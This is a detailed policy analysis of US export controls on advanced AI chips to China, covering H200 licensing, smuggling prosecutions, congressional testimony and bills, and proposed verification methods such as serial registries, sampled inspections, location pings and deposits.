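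Accounts differ on how carefully BIS used that chance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said that in some cases he told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections. Kessler had told Congress in July that BIS screened buyers and had refused some orders. Both accounts could be true if BIS rejected the worst applications and hurried the rest.

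If the objections concerned particular buyers, they could also weaken a prosecution. A company accused of deceiving BIS about its customer might argue that officials knew of the doubts and approved the sale anyway. The Matrix Churchill trial collapsed over a similar problem, but in that case a minister had encouraged the exports, which is much stronger evidence than pressure to work faster.

### Two announcements on one day

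On the day Trump announced the sales, the Justice Department made public a case against a smuggling network based in Houston, which it accused of sending, or trying to send, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China. Hao Global, the company at the center of the network, had already pleaded guilty, and authorities had arrested two men. The department was describing H200 exports as a threat to national security while the president was offering to approve them.

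Critics can argue that allowing H200 sales weakened deterrence against smuggling. A juror may doubt that shipping a chip the president was willing to sell did great harm, and a judge may impose a lighter sentence. Smugglers may also expect today's banned chip to become legal in a year or two. They could still be prosecuted for earlier sales, but that expectation could make the ban look like a temporary trade barrier that officials do not take very seriously.

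Selling an H200 to China without a license remained a crime. The government had agreed to allow sales to buyers it had screened, not to let anyone ship the chip to anyone. The January rule also kept the presumption of denial for indirect routes, so it did not encourage networks that bought chips under false pretenses and relabeled them. This distinction is legally correct, but there is little evidence on whether smugglers and jurors draw it.

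Prosecutors continued to pursue chip smuggling after the H200 announcement. They brought the Supermicro case, the largest so far, after that date, although investigators had begun work on it earlier. The guilty plea in Houston came before the policy changed, so it is not evidence of how defendants reacted to the change. Sentences and jury verdicts for H200 smuggling after December 2025 would be better evidence.

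The most recent evidence is the price of H200s on mainland China's unofficial market. AsiaOne reports that sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of the chips by the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. The price should have fallen if the announcement had led many more people to smuggle H200s, increasing supply, or if licensed chips had met much of the demand. Neither effect was large enough to offset whatever was pushing the price up, most likely the growing demand for AI. However, the figure comes from one person and is an asking price rather than the price of a completed sale.

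Comparing H200 prices with those of Blackwell servers, which stayed illegal in China, could help separate the effect of the policy from the general boom. The comparison would require reliable prices for both from before and after the announcement. Estimates of smuggling volume do not help yet, because the most detailed one ends in December 2025, when the policy changed.

Because prices are high, a licensed buyer that paid a normal price for an H200 server could now resell it at a large profit. If Nvidia never resumes licensed sales, the threat of losing access to more H200s will not deter that buyer from reselling.

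The largest buyers still have a lot to lose. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list prices, according to AsiaOne. BIS could threaten that supply if one of them diverted its H200s. An obscure assembler with an empty office has no comparable business to lose, so careful screening matters more for small buyers than for well-known ones.

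### The government's quarter share

The 25% share gives the government a financial interest in the trade it polices. If the share applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales last quarter, the government would receive about $600 million, whereas it receives nothing from an application it refuses. If BIS stopped further sales after discovering that a buyer had diverted its chips, the government would lose revenue and have to admit a mistake.

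The amount is tiny compared with the federal budget, so money alone is unlikely to sway many decisions. The political interest is probably greater, because the president negotiated the arrangement himself and officials who report to him then had to decide whether individual sales were safe. The pressure The Information described would fit such a conflict, but its sources did not say the revenue share was the reason. Japan's trade ministry and the US Commerce Department had similar conflicts in the machine tool cases without taking a share of the sales.

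The share also resembles the tariffs in the smuggling models. If Nvidia passes it on to customers, it raises the price of legal chips and gives even approved buyers some reason to buy unofficially. This effect was probably minor at the unofficial prices of late 2026.

The administration also defended the sales on grounds other than revenue. In the January rule, BIS argued that the sales would support American leadership in AI, while the conditions on them would keep China's computing power from overtaking America's. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Kessler said in January that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology". Jensen Huang has also argued that America benefits when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology.

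FDD rejects this argument. It argues that the H200 is far better than any Chinese alternative, and that China is using it to relieve a shortage until its own chips improve. FDD expects Chinese companies to drop American chips once they can. Beijing's import limits partly support both positions. They suggest that Chinese officials saw a real danger of the dependence the administration hoped for, but were willing to give up a great deal of computing power to avoid it.

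Neither position addresses diversion. Even if the sales are good policy, officials need to know whether the chips stayed with the approved buyers. The approved buyers Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have ties to the Chinese military, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If one of them used chips at its approved site to help the military, counting the chips would not reveal it.

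### Jensen Huang before the Senate

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, two days after his closed interview with House lawmakers. He said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), was more carefully limited. He said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. Much as he had told the House, he said he had not believed this of Megaspeed. These claims are about what Nvidia and Huang believed, so they could be true even if customers diverted many chips.

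The hearing established that Huang now accepts that smuggling happens. It did not establish whether Nvidia knowingly took part, which may be the most important legal question. Under American export regulations, a company can "know" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials may infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Investigators will therefore want to establish what warnings Nvidia's staff received about particular customers and how they responded.

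Huang also told the committee that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang acknowledged that until recently he had not clearly understood the company's place in geopolitics. His acknowledgement is some evidence that Nvidia's earlier precautions were too weak, though not an admission that they broke the law. His written statement did not discuss the licensed H200s.

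Senators from both parties were skeptical. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its relevant records. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China and asked why the government had allowed them.

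The hearing also raised questions about the government's independence from Nvidia. Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice in November, while Huang was briefly out as chief executive, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Neither contact shows that anyone interfered with an investigation, but they could give a smuggler's lawyer, or a Chinese buyer deciding how seriously to take a license condition, reason to wonder how hard the administration would press the company.

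Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may be the next witness. The committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

### Bills before Congress

Brian Mast, the Republican who released the license records, also sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which his committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and other rival countries, and would give Congress time to block a sale, much as it can with large arms exports. Lawmakers would see the buyers and quantities before the chips shipped, rather than six months after the approvals.

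The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a means of verifying their location. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Location checks could help show whether an approved buyer still had its H200s, which congressional review would do little to reveal.

In mid-November Stanciuc reported that Congress was moving to tighten the controls. Any bill that does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next one.

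## Designing a licensed channel for AI chips

A well-designed channel for AI chips would let officials quickly find out, for example, how many of the H200s stored in Hong Kong were licensed. Governments have tried most parts of such a channel on other goods, but a few of the measures researchers now propose for chips have no track record.

### Ban, license, trusted customer or report

A ban makes smuggling easiest to recognize, as it did for H200s in China until December 2025. But it leaves officials with no buyer to inspect and no future sales to withhold. Companies that would have settled for a legal chip must go without or turn to smugglers. Smugglers can also get around a ban on one country by buying chips in another, such as Malaysia.

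Individual licenses give investigators the most information about each sale. CATIC's machines were licensed for a specific address, so the presence of a press at Nanchang proved a breach before anyone had used it. The drawbacks are delay and shallow review. BIS rarely checks buyers in person before it approves a sale, and that is unlikely to change for buyers in Malaysia and Singapore.

With trusted-customer status, officials vet a data center once and then check its regular inventories. This suits a cloud company that adds chips every month. But vetting goes out of date, as it did with SMIC, and young companies may struggle to qualify. The AI Diffusion Rule would have added baseline security duties for approved data centers from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but BIS never enforced it.

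License-free sale with reporting is the least burdensome option, and BIS chose it in November 2026 for American-owned buyers in five countries. Its weakness is that nobody reviews the buyer before the sale. Advance notice, which Congress required for computer sales in 1998, partly fixes this by letting officials object before shipment.

| Channel | What a chip in the wrong place proves | Main weakness |
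|---|---|---|
| Ban | Smuggling, unless the chip arrived before the ban | No buyer to inspect or cut off |
| Individual license | A breach, if the license names the site | Slow, and mostly decided on paper |
| Trusted customer | A breach, if the chip is on the site's inventory | Vetting goes out of date |
| License-free with reporting | Little by itself | No review before shipment |

A government can use several of these at once. For Southeast Asia, the record supports trusted status for established cloud companies, individual licenses for newcomers, and advance notice for American-owned buyers. For China, it supports individual licenses only where inspectors can count the chips. Without that access, a license provides much less control than it seems to, and the case for a ban is stronger.

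Tightening one channel can also push buyers into another. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026), warns that if renting computing power becomes harder, some companies may try to buy or smuggle chips instead. It adds that each new condition gives China another reason to rely on its own chips.

### A registry of serial numbers

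Whatever the channel, officials need to know which chips went through it. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) proposed that exporters report overseas sales of advanced chips, and of computers containing them, to a central BIS registry. They were confident about this proposal but only tentative about requiring licenses for important third countries. BIS has since required licenses for five. CNAS wants owners to report re-exports and resales as well, and argues that BIS already has the legal power to require this.

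A useful entry would give the chip's serial number, its owner, the building it is in, and the license or exemption that allowed the sale. For each site, officials could then calculate:

chips that should be there = chips delivered − chips resold or moved − chips retired.

Licensing rules need to cover retired chips as carefully as resold ones. If 2% of 100,000 chips failed each year, operators would write off 2,000 annually, and a dishonest operator could list chips it had sold among the failures, much as India could have passed off diverted plutonium as scrap. Officials could ask operators to return failed chips to the manufacturer or let an auditor watch their destruction.

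Each registry entry must also match one particular chip. A dishonest operator could reuse a label on a server's case, as Chinese dealers reused the identity cards for ivory carvings. Many AI chips can be authenticated electronically, which is a better basis for a registry than a printed number.

A registry would show where much of the world's computing power is, so foreign spies would want it. Foreign companies may also not want to disclose their inventories to the U.S. government. The registry would start with a large gap for chips already sold without licenses in Southeast Asia, but a much smaller one for licensed H200s in China.

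### What 300 checks would find

Suppose BIS has licensed 100,000 chips for 50 data centers, 2,000 at each, and 1,000 chips are missing. Inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.

If the missing chips are spread evenly across the sites, each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that all 300 checks find the chip in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

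But a random draw of 300 chips would send inspectors to nearly all 50 sites. To reduce travel, they might check 60 chips at each of five randomly chosen sites. If all 1,000 missing chips came from one site, inspectors who went there would almost certainly notice that half its chips were gone, but they would have only a 10% chance of visiting it.

| How inspectors use 300 checks | Missing chips spread evenly | All missing from one site |
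|---|---|---|
| Six chips at each of the 50 sites | 95% | 98% |
| 60 chips at each of five random sites | 95% | 10% |

Diversion from one site is probably the more realistic case, because it takes only one dishonest operator. Inspectors should therefore try to visit more sites before they check more chips at each one.

Repeated visits raise the chance of reaching the bad site. If inspectors chose five sites at random every quarter, that chance would be 34% over a year. They could raise it to 40% by visiting no site twice, but an operator would then know after its visit that it was safe from inspection for the rest of the year.

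Good leads help too. If officials could draw up a list of ten suspicious sites with an 80% chance of including the bad one, visiting five would give a 40% chance of finding it in a single round. But as the Blue Lantern results illustrate, targeted checks cannot show how common diversion is, so officials should reserve some visits for sites they have no reason to suspect. If they checked 300 chips drawn from all the sites and found every one, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing.

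Visits also need to be hard to predict. The Chip Security Act, as passed by a House committee in March 2026, refers to "periodic" audits. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects that an operator who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors give short notice for the same reason. Asking to see chips with particular serial numbers offers more protection, because an operator could not substitute chips borrowed from another site.

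### How location verification works

Location verification could let officials check every running chip without a visit. In the most promising version, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. The reply includes an electronic signature that only that chip should be able to produce.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

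maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from Singapore, but not in Hong Kong, which is roughly 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since network traffic can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The method is therefore better for confirming that a chip is where it should be than for finding one that has disappeared.

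Estimates of the accuracy of location verification vary. Tang and Tran report that early versions can place a chip within a few hundred miles. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated briefing based partly on interviews with academics, gives a median error of under 100 kilometers, though half of errors are larger than the median. Either level of accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell which side of a border a chip is on when it is nearby, as in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometers from China.

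This makes the method much more useful for chips sold to Southeast Asia than for H200s licensed to China. If ByteDance sold its licensed H200s to a military laboratory in the same province, their location would barely change, and only a precise address check, usually an inspection, could reveal the sale.

The method also works only when chips are running. It offers little information while they are in transit or storage (Avellar, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026), so it would not have helped with the stockpile in Hong Kong. American authorities have tried to cover part of this gap by hiding tracking devices in some risky shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

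### Pings and visits together

The most detailed comparison of methods for tracking chips is by Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and two colleagues. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Feldgoise, reports that they judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies, or "pings", passed all four tests. Satellite positioning, video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips were not secure enough. Avellar views video more favorably, as a cheap second step before a visit, but agrees that it is easier to fake.

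The CSET researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result depends on the costs and detection rates they assumed, and nobody has yet run a large ping system on smuggled chips. The researchers still recommend physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

In the worked example, suppose 2% of the chips at an honest site fail to answer because they are broken or switched off. A typical site would then have 40 silent chips, while a site missing 1,000 chips would have 1,020. Officials would know where to inspect first. If the 1,000 missing chips came evenly from all 50 sites, each site would have about 60 silent chips. Officials might mistake that for a normal failure rate, but 300 random physical checks would probably reveal that chips were missing.

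### Where location verification stands, and the objections

At the start of December 2026, American law did not require location verification for AI chips. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate the country where some chips are running, but Tang and Tran wrote in February that it appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which would exclude the H200.

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted. The department could choose among several methods, so the bill does not guarantee pings. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the options include a company's own attestation, which would repeat the main weakness of end-user certificates. Lawmakers were considering adding the bill to the annual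 defense act, whose final text Rehman expected in December.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A system covering hundreds of thousands of chips does seem untested, but Nvidia's existing software makes it hard to call one infeasible.

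The security objection is that any feature that reports on a chip could give hackers or a government a way in. Nvidia opposes backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids them. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill does not *require* features such as a kill switch, not that it prohibits them. Foreign buyers may also worry about what a later law would add. Outside security tests and published designs could reduce these risks but not remove them.

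Privacy is a smaller problem for location pings than for most other kinds of monitoring, because a location accurate to a few hundred miles reveals almost nothing about what a customer is computing. Tang and Tran's working group was much more worried about monitoring customers' computations, which would require detailed records on many innocent users.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that setting up a ping system would cost less than $1 million. That is tiny compared with the price of the chips, but it excludes most of the cost of investigating suspicious results. In the example above, nearly 3,000 chips would not respond, and about two-thirds of those would have an innocent explanation.

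### When buyers rent the chips

Chip records do not show who is renting a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

For this, investigators need a second set of records that lists each large customer, its ultimate owner, and how much computing power it rented and when. Operators already have much of this information because they meter usage for billing. They can also cut off a customer immediately, but nobody can cut off the user of a smuggled chip. Tang and Tran's working group considered user screening and audits "quite doable" for data centers abroad, because the seller can make them a condition of the export.

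The November 2026 rule moves in this direction by requiring data centers to investigate who owns their customers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products or videos. To apply that exemption, an operator must know both who a Chinese customer is and what it is using the chips for. The Matrix Churchill trial showed how hard it can be to prove that a statement about use is false.

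The rule's threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s, is another difficulty. Some of Tang and Tran's working group thought it might have to be ten times lower, about 76 H100s, to catch customers who could split a sensitive job across ten clusters. A threshold that low could cover many ordinary start-ups and researchers. Others replied that training the most powerful models takes so much computing power that a carefully chosen threshold could spare most users. BIS could instead keep the threshold and add up each customer's rentals across operators, but it would then hold more commercial secrets and need strict limits on who could see them.

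The rule also concerns exported chips, so there may be no export to license if a Chinese company rents chips that never leave the United States. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control authority to cloud computing, but the bill was not yet law when Tang and Tran wrote.

### A cloud company and a shell company

Inspection deters only buyers who have enough to lose. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, has told lawmakers that the maximum fine is twice the value of the deal or about $374,000 per violation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. If a company bought 1,000 chips for $30 million and resold them in China at a profit of $50 million, the maximum fine would be $60 million.

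The first company is an established cloud business that expects $400 million in profit from future chip purchases. If the government can recover its gain, diversion stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds

50 / (50 + 60 + 400) = 9.8%.

Random visits to five of 50 sites would be just enough to deter the company. But if it thought there was only a one-in-four chance that BIS would cut it off, its expected loss from being caught would be $100 million, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise to 24%. Quarterly visits would still deter it, since they have a 34% chance of detection over a year.

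The most useful change for this company is therefore a credible promise, which its license could state in advance, that unexplained gaps in its counts will suspend deliveries and that it will not lose its status for unrelated reasons while its counts are clean. The United States set a poor example in 2025 when it removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's status.

The second company is a shell with no other business. It will have closed and moved its money by the time anyone investigates. Because it keeps the gain and never pays the fine, no detection rate will deter it.

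Limiting the company's first order to 50 chips would cut its possible gain to $2.5 million, which would reduce the damage but not deter the company. With a refundable deposit of $60,000 per chip, or $3 million in all, deterrence would require a chance of detection above 2.5 / 3, or 83%. Inspectors could plausibly achieve this by counting all 50 chips before returning the deposit or allowing a second order.

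Honest start-ups would also bear the cost of the deposit. At 10% annual interest, borrowing $3 million for six months costs $150,000, a tenth of the price of the chips. The seller could guarantee the deposit instead, which would give it a reason to investigate its customer. It would also still be around to pay if the chips disappeared.

After the first count, a new buyer could expand in steps. A company that started with 500 chips and doubled its stock after each clean six-monthly count would need more than four years to reach the 136,000 that Megaspeed imported in about two. This limit would slow legitimate new cloud companies and help their established rivals, so officials might allow faster growth for buyers with verified customers. BIS has already applied milder scrutiny to newcomers. Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated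 Circuits* (2025) describes a rule requiring chip factories to vet new customers and report more about riskier ones.

A patient smuggler could still build a real cloud business as a front. Grunewald and Aird estimated in 2023 that such fronts could smuggle about nine times as many chips as small shell companies could, at a lower cost per chip. Limits on new buyers would delay a front but might not stop it, so inspections have to continue after a company becomes established.

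### Penalties for sellers and rewards for informants

Sellers usually have more to lose than the intermediaries they supply. If a server maker were held responsible for missing chips, as McDonnell Douglas was for its machine tools, it would be risky for it to ignore signs that an intermediary had no customers. But strict liability for every theft would be harsh and could discourage sellers from reporting losses. A fairer rule would reduce the penalty for a seller that had checked the buyer properly and reported the missing chips quickly.

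Officials have called for heavier penalties. Peters said current fines are too small to deter bad actors, and Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called penalties before the Trump administration "anemic". CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are now rising while government training and outreach for exporters have slowed. This combination is awkward because the rules on chips have changed repeatedly and some violations are probably honest mistakes.

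CNAS also recommends paying whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Rewards could help with both kinds of buyer, because an employee can report a diversion that leaves no trace in the records. Insiders have exposed export violations before, as in the Toshiba Machine case.

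### Who would do the inspecting

BIS has grown, but not enough to count chips routinely around the world. According to GAO, it had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but no long-term workforce plan. In June 2025, only 12 export control officers were stationed abroad. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that Kessler, the BIS head, wanted 30.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million and 830 positions for fiscal 2026 (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). Its budget that year was $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. For fiscal 2027 it has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Those agents would work in the United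 States, so they could build cases against sellers but would not normally inspect data centers in Asia.

The H200 licenses show roughly how much work site checks would involve. If suppliers delivered all 879,000 AI chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026, and each site held 2,000, there would be about 440 sites. Checking each site once a year would take more than three times as many checks as BIS made in China and Hong Kong, for all goods, in an average year from 2020 to 2024.

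Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible, since in fiscal 2025 the enforcement office received $87 million and its cases produced $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But a few large cases can make up most of such a total, and inspections that deter diversion bring in no fines, so Congress should not judge inspectors by the money they collect.

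Private auditors could do some of the counting. Avellar suggests that BIS accredit them, though no such system exists yet. An auditor that depends on the seller for its next contract may be reluctant to report a discrepancy, so BIS should choose the auditor for each site even if the seller pays. Government inspectors could then recount the chips at a random sample of the audited sites.

### When a host government refuses access

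More inspectors will not help if the host government keeps them out, as China did in the late 1990s when it blocked checks on many American computers. A seller should therefore get consent to inspections from both the buyer and its government before the first shipment. Under the license terms, a refused visit should count as a failed one, and deliveries should stop until inspectors get in. Germany follows a similar policy for arms.

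This threat would matter to Malaysia or Singapore, which want American chips for their data centers. In the November rule, BIS adds that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

The threat is weaker against China, because Beijing has been limiting H200 imports itself. Pings do not fully solve the problem either, since Beijing could forbid Chinese companies to take part. If Beijing refused both visits and pings, BIS would be relying on the buyers' promises, and BIS should then license no more chips than it could tolerate losing track of.

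### Which measures have a track record

| Measure | Evidence from earlier controls | Where chips differ |
|---|---|---|
| Approved address | Helped to prove the breach at Nanchang | Chips are far easier to move than a press |
| Notice before license-free sales | Officials objected to 101 of 938 computer sales | BIS would have to review far more chips |
| Serial numbers and random counts | Nuclear safeguards and arms inspections exposed gaps | Chips change hands more often than reactor fuel |
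| Consent to visits before sale | Swiss inspectors found 31 of 40 guns missing in Lebanon | China has more power to refuse |
| Loss of future sales | Toshiba Machine's export ban cost it far more than its fine | Beijing may want fewer imports anyway |
| Location verification | None at scale | Rests on tests and simulations |
| Records of remote users | No close precedent | Rests on an analogy with end-user checks |
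| Deposits and staged orders | None in these cases | Rests on economic theory |

Each of the first five measures has worked before, though some only once and usually against a weaker government than China's. The other three could still be the most valuable, because earlier regimes never had to deal with goods that can report their own location or that a customer can use from another continent.

BIS could test location verification before relying on it by requiring pings at all licensed sites, sending inspectors to a random sample of sites regardless of the ping results, and comparing the two sets of results. Nobody collected the data needed to judge the 1999 ivory sale, but BIS can decide what to measure before chip shipments begin.
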